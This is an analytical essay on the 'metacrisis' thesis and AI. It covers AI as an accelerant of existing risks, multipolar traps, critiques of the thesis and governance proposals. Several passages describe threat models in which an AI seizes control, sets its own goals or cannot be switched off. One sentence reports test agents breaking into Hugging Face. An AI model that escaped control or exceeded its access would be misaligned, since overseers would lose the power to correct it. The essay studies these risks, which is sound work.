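*A polycrisis threat model for AI* (2025), by the Oxford philosopher Adam Bales, relies on a similar mechanism. Bales assumes a world in which no single power dominates, people can still keep up with the pace of change, and no AI has unlimited ambitions. He argues that even then, AI could cause many separate harms, including cyberattacks, disinformation, accidents and job losses, and that these could weaken society's ability to respond to any of them. Job losses and inequality might cause unrest that weakens the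 state, and repeated emergencies might exhaust institutions, as Covid exhausted British hospitals. Rich people might protect themselves and lose interest in fixing anything, and disinformation might stop the public from agreeing on what is wrong.

From there Bales sees three routes to a permanent catastrophe. A few people or states could gain extreme power, competing groups could hand over decisions to AI until no human was in charge, or an AI could seize control of a society too weak to resist. The second route is a multipolar trap, because groups that refuse to delegate lose to those that do. But most of the argument would still hold if AI were the only thing the harms had in common.

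Bales claims only that this is plausible enough to deserve study, and compares the exercise to NASA's search for ways a space mission might fail. He deliberately leaves out most of the good that AI might do, such as improving cyberdefence. He also notes that one harm could reduce another, for instance if a dramatic accident led to careful regulation. He gives reasons to watch for combinations of harms, but does not estimate how likely those combinations are or present evidence that rivalry underlies all the harms.

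### The dispute over progress

By the usual measures, life has become much better, which one might not expect if rivalry and uncounted costs have been at work for centuries. The Swedish physician Hans Rosling, in *Factfulness* (2018), and the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), collected the long-run figures. Around 1800, more than four in ten children died before age five, and now fewer than one in twenty do. Average life expectancy has risen from about 30 years to more than 70.

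The Consilience Project replies that optimists pick favourable statistics and ignore the harms. It says that much of the gain in life expectancy comes from fewer deaths in infancy, and that there is little evidence that people spend their extra years in good health. The first point is true, but the survival of those children is itself an enormous improvement. As for the second, the World Health Organization estimates that between 2000 and 2019 healthy life expectancy rose by more than five years and total life expectancy by more than six, so most of the added years were healthy.

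The essay also says that about as many people live in extreme poverty now as in 1800, but the world's population has grown from about 1 billion to more than 8 billion, so the share in extreme poverty has fallen to about an eighth of what it was. The essay makes a stronger point when it objects that estimates in dollars can miss what people once got from common land, hunting and their own crops. It also points out that school enrolment has risen while reading and mathematics results have fallen in several rich countries.

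Its longest example is artificial fertiliser. Industrial production using the Haber-Bosch process, which turns nitrogen from the air into ammonia, began in 1913. According to the essay, almost two-fifths of the people now alive would not exist without it. The essay then lists several pages of harms, including dead zones at sea, polluted drinking water, the loss of traditional crop varieties, and greenhouse gas emissions from fertiliser supply chains, which make up about 2% of the world total.

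The list could help people reduce those harms, but most of its entries are not quantified, so they cannot be weighed against billions of lives. Leaded petrol is a much better example of false progress, since its harm was enormous and engines could run without it. The essay also chooses its inventions, including lead, asbestos, DDT and thalidomide, for the damage they did. These examples cannot show that most inventions do more harm than people expect, and the essay criticises the optimists for the same selective use of examples.

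The two sides mostly discuss different aspects of war. Pinker emphasises the long-term decline in deaths from violence, while the Consilience Project emphasises recent wars and the increasing destructive power of weapons. Living conditions can improve every year even as the risk of a catastrophe grows. The gains in health and wealth are therefore strong evidence against the view that progress has been an illusion, but only weak evidence against the view that the worst possible outcome has become more likely.

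The Consilience Project recommends "yellow teaming" for future inventions. Before a product is released, a team examines its wider effects, including what materials it needs, who gains power from it and how it changes its users' habits, then redesigns it to prevent harm. This might have caught the danger of leaded petrol, since scientists already knew that lead was poisonous. But the Project also says that companies that pay to prevent harm lose to competitors that do not, so yellow teaming would need to be required by law or by an agreement between companies.

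### Traps that people have escaped

Researchers have studied whether such agreements can last. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, gathered cases of shared pastures, forests, fisheries and irrigation systems in *Governing the Commons* (1990). In the Swiss village of Törbel, a rule from 1517 let farmers send only as many cows to the summer pasture as they could feed through the winter. At Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred fishers drew lots each September for a list of fishing spots, then moved along by one spot every day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. If someone took a good spot out of turn, the fisher whose turn it was would be there to object.

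Ostrom found that lasting arrangements tended to have clear membership, rules that the users could change, monitors who answered to the users, and penalties that started small. The users had changed the payoffs themselves, without needing human nature to improve or an all-powerful ruler to step in. She also described failures, including other Turkish fisheries where no such system took hold.

Rutt raised Ostrom's work in his conversation with Schmachtenberger, who agrees with part of it. Schmachtenberger said that in a group of up to about 150 people, everyone sees what everyone else does, so people seldom gain by cheating. He thinks this breaks down once people can harm strangers and hide the accounts. Ostrom's main cases involved between 50 and 15,000 people, so they show that cooperation can work in groups far larger than 150, but not that it can work globally.

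The Montreal Protocol did apply worldwide. It controls ozone-destroying chemicals, including some that Midgley had also helped to invent as safe refrigerants. Besides the trade restrictions, it set up a fund in 1990 that paid for poorer countries to switch to other chemicals. Governments have now phased out about 99% of the controlled substances, and scientists expect the ozone layer over most of the world to return to its 1980 condition by around 2040.

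The story also partly supports Schmachtenberger's argument. Some of the replacement chemicals turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, as one would expect if people solve problems too narrowly. In 2016 governments amended the treaty at Kigali to cut those as well. Step 2 of his argument helps explain the mistake, but step 4 gives no reason to expect that governments would correct it.

Carbon dioxide is a harder case, because almost every industry produces it. Rutt suggested a tax of $50 a ton, rising by $10 a year to $200, with an equal charge on imports from countries that had no such tax. Schmachtenberger replied that other countries would go on buying the cheaper goods, the untaxed economies would grow faster, and voters would demand repeal. The European Union has since tried a version of Rutt's import charge, which began to apply to goods such as steel and cement in January 2026. The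 case for Rutt's milder programme will look much stronger if trading partners respond by taxing carbon themselves, but if Europe gives up the charge under pressure, Schmachtenberger will have been right about one of the most important traps.

### Could anyone test the theory?

The claim that the risks share a single root is much harder to test than a forecast about one import charge. The number of roots varies. Schmachtenberger's short statement on Civilization Emerging traces all human-caused catastrophic risks to two generator functions, but he described a third to Rutt. In Civilization Emerging's outline, the claim covers "[Almost] all" the risks, and the list of examples ends with "etc." He told Rutt that it was possible to prove that no risk falls outside his three causes, but that they did not have time to go through the proof.

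Defenders of the argument can also easily explain away counterexamples. Schmachtenberger said he knew of no way to remove the advantage of cheating while private property remained. The Soviet Union abolished most private ownership of land and industry, yet its planners still drained much of the Aral Sea to grow cotton and built a huge secret biological weapons programme. He could answer that the Soviet state was competing with America and its managers with one another. That is true, but if every kind of rivalry counts, almost no society is free of the alleged cause, which makes it hard to test the claim by comparing societies.

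Rivalry varies, however, so one can check whether several dangers fall together when it eases. When the Cold War ended, the great powers became less hostile, and the world's stock of nuclear warheads has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. But carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than 60% since 1990. A defender of the one-crisis argument might say that economic rivalry replaced military rivalry. In that case "rivalry" covers at least two things that can move in opposite directions, and each may need its own remedy.

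The historical evidence for inevitable collapse is weak too. *Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* lists Easter Island, the Maya and Mesopotamia among Schmachtenberger's examples of societies that damaged their environment and collapsed. But an ancient DNA study published in 2024 found no sign of the population crash that supposedly struck Easter Island before Europeans came, and millions of people still speak Mayan languages. Schmachtenberger also says that today's civilisation is the first to cover the whole world, which makes older collapses a poor guide to whether it will collapse.

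His defenders can fairly reply that nobody can rerun civilisation as an experiment, and that waiting for proof of a global catastrophe would be foolish. This is a good reason to study the theory and take modest precautions, but not to stop working on particular dangers or to rebuild the economy based on the theory. Rutt noticed a related difficulty. If people cannot predict how a complex system will react to a change, they cannot predict what a new kind of civilisation would do either. The piecemeal reformers already deal with this uncertainty in the usual way, by trying small changes and keeping the ones that work.

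### Judging AI one danger at a time

If critics of the single-crisis theory are right, AI's benefits and harms can be judged one by one, without deciding whether AI as a whole is good or bad for the crisis. An AI that designs proteins may help cure diseases but may also help someone make a toxin. Critics would count the medicines as a gain and deal with the toxins separately, for example by requiring companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their orders. They would address job losses with measures such as retraining or income support, and accidents with testing and legal liability. Schmachtenberger would also ask whether the same AI gives companies and armies another reason to race, and would count that against the benefit. Critics would do so only if there was evidence that such a race existed and did harm.

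Bales's work suggests that regulators who look at each danger separately should also keep some capacity in reserve, because they may miss combinations that would overwhelm the same hospitals, courts or power grids. They can do this without a theory of where the dangers come from.

AI is unusual among technologies because it can affect so many dangers at once, even if they have no common root. In the example of the ten dangers, an AI that made each one a fifth more likely would raise the yearly chance of disaster from 9.6% to 11.4%, a larger increase than adding an eleventh danger of the same size would cause. An AI that made each one a fifth less likely would lower the chance to 7.7%, a larger reduction than eliminating any one of them would achieve.

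## 2023: The case that AI speeds up every existing risk

Six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Schmachtenberger explained on The Great Simplification why he thinks AI speeds up existing risks. He told Hagens that he was not an AI expert and that his subject was how people think about progress and risk.

Schmachtenberger made two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that companies, armies and governments now use AI to reach goals that people still choose, so any harm those goals already cause grows faster too. The second is that a future AI might set its own goals and be impossible to switch off. It might, for instance, dismantle the living world to use the atoms for something else. He takes this possibility very seriously, but counts it as one more danger alongside engineered pandemics and climate change.

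The claims imply different remedies. If engineers made every AI perfectly obedient, the danger of an AI with its own goals would disappear, but a fishing company could still use AI to find the last shoals of tuna.

He also accepts that AI will do a lot of good. It might speed up the development of cancer cures, better batteries and cleaner nuclear power. He said that if he had a daughter dying of cancer, he would not want to hear anyone suggest slowing down the systems that might save her. Most people have some goal they feel this strongly about, which helps explain why slowing AI down is so unpopular with people who use it.

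### A technology that improves all the others

AI can help people design better drones and viruses, which a nuclear weapon cannot do. It can also help with propaganda, marketing, finance and the design of chips for the next AI. People often call a technology "dual-use" when it has civilian and military applications. Schmachtenberger calls AI "omni use" because developing it for one good purpose also makes it easier for everyone else to pursue every other purpose.

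One of his examples was a chemical database that could help someone find either a medicine or a poison. Fabio Urbina and colleagues at a small American drug company had already tried this in 2022. They took software that designed new medicines and penalised toxicity, and changed it to reward toxicity instead. In under six hours it proposed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers made none of them, and anyone who wanted to would still have needed ingredients, equipment and skill.

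Schmachtenberger thinks a shortage of skill has protected people until now. Those who want to kill strangers are often in no state to master a difficult technology or organise a team, and AI could do some of that for them. His argument also applies to people who mean no harm. If AI makes mining cheaper, companies will dig up deposits that were not worth digging before. This is a rebound effect, and everyone involved may be acting legally.

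### Why it is hard to refuse, or to wait

Schmachtenberger used a thought experiment about the plough to show how a useful technology becomes compulsory, though he said events did not happen in exactly this way anywhere. One people hunts buffalo and believes in the buffalo's spirit, so it refuses to castrate an animal and whip it all day to pull a plough. A neighbouring people is willing to do this, and it harvests more food, raises more children and survives more hard winters. When the two peoples compete, the farmers win. The farmers' beliefs also change, because it is hard to keep revering an animal they beat every day.

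His modern example is high-speed trading, where no human can compete without software. States reason the same way. *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?* (Sinha, 2026) quotes President Trump telling the United Nations in September that "whoever wins 'super intelligence', wins".

Still, a technology is compulsory only for those who have to compete with its users. Someone saving for a pension can ignore high-speed trading. Schmachtenberger mentioned the Amish as an extreme case of rejecting technology. They number about 400,000 in North America, and their population has been doubling roughly every 20 years. They can refuse tractors partly because American law stops better-equipped neighbours from seizing their farms. States have no such protection from one another, so his argument is much stronger for armies than for households.

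Companies also find it hard to delay a product while they study its risks. A company that mainly sees the opportunity releases the product early, wins customers and spends some of the money on lobbying. One that studies the risks first enters the market late, or concludes that the product is unsafe and never sells it. In that case, Schmachtenberger said, its staff "just get to sit on their knowledge of the problem". He added that directors seldom pay for the damage themselves, so a fine smaller than the profit is just a business expense.

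In 2016, Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg had described a similar problem that does not require greed. Suppose ten labs independently assess a product that does more harm than good, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. The chance that all ten get it right is 0.9 to the tenth power, or about 35%. So there is about a 65% chance that at least one lab releases it, although every lab is honest and usually right.

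A rule that applies to every lab can change this. American drug companies cannot gain by skipping clinical trials, because they cannot legally sell a drug without them. The companies are rich enough to lobby against this rule, yet trials are still compulsory.

### What a list of goals leaves out

Schmachtenberger thinks any list of goals given to an AI would leave out something that matters, and that a powerful enough AI would sacrifice it. War and addiction can raise GDP, so a government might tell an AI to reduce inequality and cut carbon emissions as well as raise GDP, but in his view that list would still be incomplete.

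Suppose a city asks an AI to divide $100 million among roads, schools and parks, but scores it only on traffic and exam results. Every dollar moved from parks to roads or schools raises the score, so eventually the parks get nothing. An official with the same targets might do this too, but slowly enough for residents to complain. If the city then adds parks to the score, the AI can take the money from libraries.

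In 2020 Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then at Berkeley, proved a version of this. In their model, a person cares about several things and gives an AI a goal that covers only some of them. They worked out the conditions under which pursuing that goal indefinitely makes the person worse off without limit. They also found that the person could do better by updating the goal along the way. Their result supports Schmachtenberger's warning about fixed lists, but it also suggests a more ordinary remedy than his, which is for people to keep the power to change the list and to change it often.

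His own remedy is wisdom, which he defines as the difference between what the best available list recommends and what people should actually do. This definition doesn't include a way to close that gap, and he acknowledged near the end of the conversation that putting wisdom into practice is "a real tricky thing".

### The market as a superintelligence

Schmachtenberger believes people already live with something like a badly aligned AI. He described companies, states and the world as a whole as "already a general autonomous super intelligence". He defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, and the market achieves a huge range of them. It pays some people to look for new ways of turning the world into money and others to exploit whatever the first group finds. In computing terms, the market runs a search and then an optimisation, using human brains as processors.

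Adam Smith thought this undirected process would usually serve the public. Schmachtenberger agrees that it would if people wanted only things that improved their lives and chose sensibly among them. But companies have learned to create demand for things that don't improve people's lives, and prices leave out much of the damage.

He left the argument unfinished, saying a few minutes from the end that they had not yet settled whether the market as a whole was a superintelligence. By the usual definition it isn't, because it is not an AI and has no plan. Buyers want low prices, sellers want high ones, and many participants would be happy to see others fail. Governments have also repeatedly overridden it, for instance by abolishing the slave trade and banning leaded petrol.

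The comparison can also support optimism. If the market is a misaligned superintelligence, people have lived with one for centuries and have partly controlled it with laws. Schmachtenberger could answer that the market has always needed people as workers and customers, and that they can strike, quit or vote. An economy that ran on AI might not need them. This is a good answer, but it relies on a difference between AI and the market, so we can learn less about AI from the market than he suggests.

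He concludes from this that nobody can safely build general AI under present incentives. He argues that builders with narrow goals make AI that serves those goals, and that more capable AI will destroy more in pursuing them. Only a group whose goal was "the thriving of all life in perpetuity" could avoid this, and he says even that group could just "possibly, possibly" succeed.

He overstates the danger of narrow goals. A narrow goal endangers everything else when whoever pursues it has nearly unlimited power and nobody can intervene. A hospital's AI built only to read X-rays does not threaten the oceans. His standard would also disqualify every institution that has ever existed, and probably any that reformers might build. It is easier to defend the weaker conclusion that competing companies have reasons to build general AI before they know how to control it.

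### Did electricity do the same?

Most of these mechanisms would have applied to electricity in 1890. It improved both hospitals and munitions factories, and manufacturers who kept their steam engines eventually fell behind. In the 1880s, companies strung dangerous wires above the streets of New York, and the city forced them underground only after several people had died. Power companies tracked how much electricity they sold and ignored the smoke from their plants.

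People then made electricity much safer, with insulation, fuses and building codes, and few would now give it up. So the mechanisms do not prove that a technology does more harm than good. But coal-fired power stations became one of the largest sources of carbon dioxide, so electricity accelerated at least one part of the metacrisis.

Unlike electricity, AI already helps to write and test its own successors. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) thinks the only fundamental disagreement left is whether AI could eventually do everything people do, and do it better. If it can, competition will force far more change on people than electricity did. A factory that installed electric motors still needed workers, but a company whose rivals were fully automated might have to do without them.

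AI also spreads faster, since copying a model takes hours and wiring a country took decades. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (Sornette, Lera and Wu, 2026) presents a version of the accelerant argument that centres on speed. It argues that human societies have always had conflicting goals and have survived partly because change was slow. Laws took years to pass, and a failure in one country or industry often stayed there. General AI, in this account, would remove those delays and force old conflicts into the open before institutions could adapt. The paper calls this an "endogenous" risk, one that arises inside society, as opposed to the "exogenous" danger of a machine that escapes and attacks. Schmachtenberger draws a similar distinction between AI as an accelerant of existing risks and AI as one more risk.

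Banking offers some evidence that delays matter. In 2008 customers withdrew about $17 billion from Washington Mutual, an American bank, over ten days. In March 2023 customers of Silicon Valley Bank, many of them using their phones, tried to withdraw $42 billion in a single day. The bank's underlying problem, losses on its bonds, was a familiar one, but its managers had hours to react instead of days. Regulators also moved quickly and guaranteed all the deposits that weekend. AI could likewise help governments notice and respond to problems faster, but Sornette and colleagues say little about this and provide no data on whether AI would speed up the risks or the responses more.

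They disagree with Schmachtenberger about what AI should aim for, because they think humanity has no coherent set of interests. Imagine three equal groups of voters:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Group 1** | Cheap energy | Clean air | Security |
| **Group 2** | Clean air | Security | Cheap energy |
| **Group 3** | Security | Cheap energy | Clean air |

Two groups out of three prefer cheap energy to clean air, two prefer clean air to security, and two prefer security to cheap energy, so the majority's preferences form a cycle. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, the only way to combine such rankings that meets a few reasonable conditions is to let one person decide everything.

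This is a difficulty for anyone who wants an AI to serve "the thriving of all life", because people would disagree about what thriving means. But Arrow's theorem applies only to methods based on rankings, so it does not rule out methods that also count how strongly people feel. Sornette and colleagues also accept that nearly everyone wants humanity to survive. That agreement might be enough to prevent a catastrophe, even if people never agreed on anything better.

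### Defenders have AI too

Schmachtenberger said that AI can make everyone better able to act on their motives, whatever those are, including doctors who track epidemics and officials who inspect factories. To conclude that all the risks grow, he also has to show that people who cause harm gain more from AI than people who prevent it. He believes they do, because causing harm is often more profitable than preventing it.

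In computer security that is often wrong, since companies lose money when somebody hacks them. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, write in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026) that for years anyone has been able to download programs that find software flaws far faster than a person can. Defenders gained more from these programs than attackers did, partly because defenders had better access to the systems they were testing. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the early internet first went through a bad period, when 15-year-olds could knock major websites offline.

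According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *No to laissez faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Anthropic withheld a model called Mythos from general release because it was so good at hacking. Through Project Glasswing, companies including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase used it to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic remained a leading company after holding back the model, which counts against the idea that those who worry about risk always lose. But Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that models anyone can download are only months behind the best ones, so defenders have only a short head start.

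A head start also helps some defenders more than others. Suppose an AI finds 100 serious flaws in a widely used program, and its makers fix 90 before attackers get a similar AI. Organisations that install the update have ten flaws left, but a hospital that hasn't installed it still has all 100, and attackers can study the update to find 90 of them. Narayanan and Kapoor list schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies among the systems most at risk, and want governments to pay for their defence.

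Some victims, such as fish and people not yet born, cannot use software to defend themselves, but others can act for them. In 2024, the nonprofit Global Fishing Watch used AI to search satellite images and found that about three-quarters of the world's industrial fishing vessels did not appear in public tracking systems, though someone still has to stop the ships. Schmachtenberger's argument is therefore most convincing when the victims have no money or vote, and least convincing when they are rich companies.

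### The forecast of slow change

Narayanan and Kapoor also wrote *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025), the best-known case for expecting AI to change the world gradually. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed almost everything, but over decades. They think AI will remain a tool under human control and that the usual idea of superintelligence is incoherent.

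Their reasoning starts from the stages between a discovery and its effects. Jotwell, a website that reviews legal scholarship, illustrates these with law firms. Building a better language model is invention, turning it into a tool for legal research is innovation, and persuading firms to use it is diffusion. Each stage has its own delays, and a better model removes few of them, because firms still have to retrain staff, change their habits and satisfy regulators. Sornette and colleagues expect AI to remove these delays.

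Like Schmachtenberger, Narayanan blames incentives. The podcast Capitalisn't's *What Everyone's Getting Wrong About AI, with Arvind Narayanan* credits him with the idea that fear of AI is ultimately fear of capitalism. The two disagree about whether anyone is in control. Narayanan argues in an interview quoted in the Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) that an AI's power depends partly on where people deploy it, and "that environment is something that we control". In a multipolar trap, nobody involved controls the situation. Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), a summary of the essay, gives one example for each side. Airlines have good reason to be safe because everyone can see who is responsible for a crash, while social media companies have seldom had to answer for the harm they do.

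The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, rejects most of this. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI diffuses slowly and that AI progress has strict speed limits.

So far, the economy of 2026 fits the slow forecast fairly well. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. Narayanan and Kapoor say he agrees with them about jobs, since American growth was average, unemployment was below 5%, and even occupations that seemed easy to automate were growing. In November the historian Lee Vinsel (2026) wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that people were taking up AI "in the most normal way imaginable". But the forecast covers decades, and these results come from its first 20 months.

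Thompson is much more worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons, and the forecast offers little reassurance about them. The forecast points out that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt anything. If criminals pick up a new tool in a week and hospitals need three years, slow diffusion makes the hospitals less safe. Mythos, and the OpenAI test agents that broke into Hugging Face in July, show how quickly new abilities can become a security problem.

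Narayanan's position on self-improving AI has also shifted. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (September 2025), he and Kapoor wrote that the field was nowhere close to it, and that 2027 would look "pretty much like the world in 2025". In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) told machine-learning researchers in *What will be left for us to work on?* that his framework holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through self-improvement. He said people should take this possibility seriously, although he was not very worried about it himself. An August essay listed in Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* reports that AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. It drew on two case studies, and AI has improved since.

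A laboratory breakthrough would not refute the forecast, because the two authors expect AI's effects to be slow even if its abilities advance quickly. They do make some testable predictions in the guide, where they say AI will not do much better than trained people at forecasting elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If the second prediction failed, it would matter a great deal to Schmachtenberger, because an AI that persuasive would help every advertiser and propagandist.

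The weakest part of their case is its reliance on government. They want ordinary policymaking to make society more resilient, through better early warnings, more money for defence and closer checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But in their 2026 essay they say that decades of accumulating vetoes and procedures have crippled the American government's ability to do such things. Schmachtenberger would say he has been describing this all along. Alternatively, Congress may just be slow, and a serious accident might speed it up.

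Jem Bendell, a British writer on sustainability who has been predicting societal collapse since 2018, only partly agrees with Schmachtenberger. His *After the Alarm* (November 2025) lists environmental, consumer, societal, existential and governance risks from AI. The governance risks include AI companies' efforts to escape liability for the harm their products do, a mechanism Schmachtenberger also describes. Bendell recommends managing these risks instead of rejecting the technology, and insists that commercial pressures "are not forces of nature". He notes that activists use AI to investigate pollution and corruption, and he has used it himself to plan a pond and to discuss surgery on his kitten's knee with three vets.

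He also runs a chatbot based on his book about collapse, and would like to move it off infrastructure that adds to the power of large American companies. He writes that he may shut it down if he has made no progress by the end of 2026. As an author, he can do that without being conquered by a rival.

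## 2023 to 2026: AI as part of a better way of making collective decisions

An individual like Bendell can give up his chatbot, but Schmachtenberger thinks a society that gives up a powerful technology loses most of its influence over what happens next. On The Great Simplification, he called this kind of refusal naive. He said China took over Tibet because it was stronger, not because Tibetan culture gave people less fulfilling lives. He therefore wants AI to be part of the remedy.

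Schmachtenberger reached this conclusion by ruling out two alternatives. In the first, markets continue to steer the economy and companies use AI to compete, which makes them more efficient and increases their externalities. He thinks these externalities are so large that if everyone had to pay for them, "the market would collapse as we understand it". In the second, an AI tracks every cost and works out what everybody should produce. This AI would be a singleton, with unchecked power that he regards as dystopian.

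Schmachtenberger argued that the remaining option is a new form of collective intelligence, meaning a group's ability to solve problems and decide together through markets, votes or discussion. Markets already do this in one way. When a drought ruins a harvest, the price of wheat rises and millions of people use less of it, though most have never heard of the drought. But the price doesn't reflect the damage to the river that farmers drained to save the crop. Schmachtenberger wants a system that coordinates as many people as a market does, takes such damage into account, and has no single ruler. It would use AI "just in the same way that democracy required employing the printing press".

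The comparison only partly supports his argument, because a new means of communication makes new institutions possible, but people still have to fight over which ones they get. Printing let large numbers of people read the same news and argue about it, which a democracy much bigger than Athens could hardly do without. But Gutenberg was printing by about 1450, more than three centuries before the American constitution. During that time, kings printed decrees, the Catholic Church printed lists of forbidden books, and a manual for hunting witches sold very well. China and Korea had printing for longer than Europe and did not hold elections.

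Ruling out two extremes also leaves many possible arrangements between them. Since 1995 the American government has limited the total sulphur dioxide that power stations may emit and let their owners trade permits. Emissions have fallen by more than 90% since 1990, partly because of other rules and cheap natural gas. An elected government set the limit and let a market determine how the cuts were shared among power stations. Schmachtenberger would answer that no government can set such limits for the whole world, and he has been right so far about carbon dioxide. But that could be a reason to try extending existing arrangements like this one before inventing a new kind.

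### The conditions he attached

Schmachtenberger's plan depends on using limited tools instead of general AI, and on builders whose aims are broad enough. It also requires that power stay divided and that AI help people deal with one another rather than replace them.

Suppose a city asks its residents about a new bridge and gets 10,000 written comments. An AI that sorts the comments into themes for a public meeting would meet these conditions fairly well, but one that reads them and decides whether to build the bridge would not. Even sorting gives some power to whoever runs the software, who might quietly drop complaints about noise. An auditor can check for this by picking 100 comments at random and looking for each of them in the results. If the software has lost 5% of the comments, the auditor has only about a 0.6% chance of finding all 100. Nobody has a comparably easy way to check an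 AI that plans an economy.

He thinks people who know one another well can often decide wisely, but "then scale messes it up". He wants AI to help with this problem, and asked whether computing tools could make some of what works in a small group work for a nation or the world. Since 2024, researchers have begun to test such tools on groups of strangers.

### The narrow path

Tristan Harris, a former design ethicist at Google who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, drew on the same picture to advise who should have AI. In *The Narrow Path* (Harris, 2025), a TED talk, he described two policies. Under "Let It Rip", companies publish their models, governments don't interfere, and every 16-year-old can get the latest AI. Harris expects this to end in chaos, with widespread deepfakes, more hacking and new biological dangers. Under "Lock It Down", only a few trusted companies or states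 may have powerful AI. He expects this to end in dystopia, because those few would gain enormous wealth and the means to watch everyone. He recommends a narrow path between the two, where AI's power is "matched with responsibility at every level".

The image is slightly misleading, because a country can face both dangers at once. Criminals can use a downloaded model while the police use a secret one to watch everybody, and a moderate amount of openness would prevent neither. Harris's proposal therefore depends almost entirely on what he means by responsibility. His first steps, which give some idea, are to make developers liable for harm their products do, protect whistleblowers, restrict manipulative AI companions for children and campaign against mass surveillance.

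Liability law can affect whether a company runs safety tests. Suppose a company can save $10 million by skipping tests that would remove a 1% chance of a $2 billion disaster. If the victims bear the damage, skipping the tests is profitable. If the company has to pay, skipping them creates an expected loss of $20 million, which is more than it saves, so it runs the tests. But a company worth only $500 million can't pay more than that, so its expected loss is $5 million and it skips the tests unless the law also requires it to buy insurance.

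In an April 2026 interview that The Singju Post (2026) transcribed, Harris connected the narrow path with Schmachtenberger's third attractor and proposed "self-improving governance" as an alternative to self-improving AI. AI would look for laws that no longer serve a purpose and suggest how to rewrite them. Citizens would use online tools to find what they agree on, an approach he credited to Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister. He also announced a national dialogue on AI and imagined a web page showing that 600,000 people had voted and 96% of them wanted international limits.

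A page like that would create common knowledge: everybody knows that everybody else knows. This could be enough to make two companies act carefully if each would do so when it expected the other to, but not if each gains by rushing whatever the other does. Because 600,000 volunteers are not a random sample, the share of the public that wants limits could be well below 96%.

The interviewer, Chris Williamson, asked whether government could ever move that fast. He had good reason to doubt it, because if a new generation of AI appears every six months and a law takes three years, the law is six generations out of date when it takes effect. If AI tools cut the three years to one, the law would still be two generations behind, or one if AI development also slowed to one generation a year. Harris accepted that people would "probably need to slow down the technology" too. Some of the delay in lawmaking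 is also useful, since hearings and appeals give people time to notice mistakes, including those in AI-written drafts.

### From a picture to a plan

*Metacrisis as a Framework for AI Governance* includes a useful test for proposals like these. The third future counts as an attractor, and not just a utopia, only if the present system could realistically turn into it. According to the essay, most work on AI policy and company standards guards against chaos, and researchers who worried as much about tyranny would choose different priorities. Its suggestions include more research on how people might use AI to seize power, AI advisers that help officials and citizens anticipate risks, and "cooperative AI", meaning systems that are good at cooperating and at helping people cooperate.

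AI advisers and cooperative systems could also do harm, depending largely on who gets their help. An excellent adviser would make a dictator more dangerous, and companies that cooperate better may use that skill to fix prices.

*A planetary AI copilot network to overcome the Metacrisis* proposes a decentralised network of AI advisers for everyone. Digital Gaia, which has been designing decision tools for farming and land use since 2022, presents this network as the third attractor. The paper gives the example of Fatima, an imagined leader of a community farm in Mexico who can't rely on getting fertiliser. Her farm has its own adviser, one of 600 million, which runs on her phone and combines satellite images, weather data and the farm's accounts with a simulation of the fields.

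A local agronomist uses the adviser to work out why some of Fatima's old maize grows so well in poor soil. The plant's aboveground roots are covered in mucus containing bacteria that take nitrogen from the air. Fatima plants more of it and shares the finding, but keeps the genetic data private. Other farmers hear of it through their own advisers and buy her seed. A plant scientist then transfers the trait to other varieties, sharing the proceeds with Fatima's community, and the world's maize fields need half as much fertiliser.

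Maize like this exists. In 2018 Allen Van Deynze and colleagues reported that a variety from Oaxaca got between 29% and 82% of its nitrogen from the air. They found this without a planetary network, though one might have spread the news faster. The halving of fertiliser use is part of Digital Gaia's story, and nobody has measured it.

Fatima would join the network even if nobody else cared about the environment, as an attractor requires. But her case is easy, because the most profitable maize also pollutes the least. Suppose another farmer would lose $500 a year by leaving a strip of land unfertilised, but doing so would save ten fishers downstream $200 each. An adviser that works for the farmer will recommend using the fertiliser. If the fishers have advisers too, the software might arrange for each of them to pay the farmer $100. That would leave the farmer $500 better off and each fisher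 $100 better off, in a deal they might never have found on their own.

Each fisher would do better still by letting the others pay, and if more than five of them try this, the farmer loses money and the deal collapses. Somebody also has to check that the farmer leaves the strip alone. AI can make bargains much easier to find, which will free people from some traps, but in the others people already know the better bargain and can't enforce it.

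### Would wise builders lose?

In 2023, Hagens asked whether armies and giant companies would outcompete charities that built AI in the service of all life. Schmachtenberger more or less agreed that they would: "To be honest, it doesn't look good." He said restraint has to come first, and that enough of the people now racing would have to see that they are making a mistake and agree to slow down. When Hagens asked whether to begin by making the most powerful people wiser, Schmachtenberger said one could also give wise people more power, or make larger groups both wiser and more powerful, but he did not choose among these options.

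On The Great Simplification (March 2026), Harris described how the AI race draws in people who share these worries. People at AI companies, including Anthropic, had told him that policymakers listen to a company about safety only if it is near the front of the race, so a company that wants rules has to race to be heard. Hagens wondered about places that stay out of the race. He said they would lose by current measures such as GDP but might have "fully functioning humans". Like the Amish, they would depend on stronger neighbours to leave them alone.

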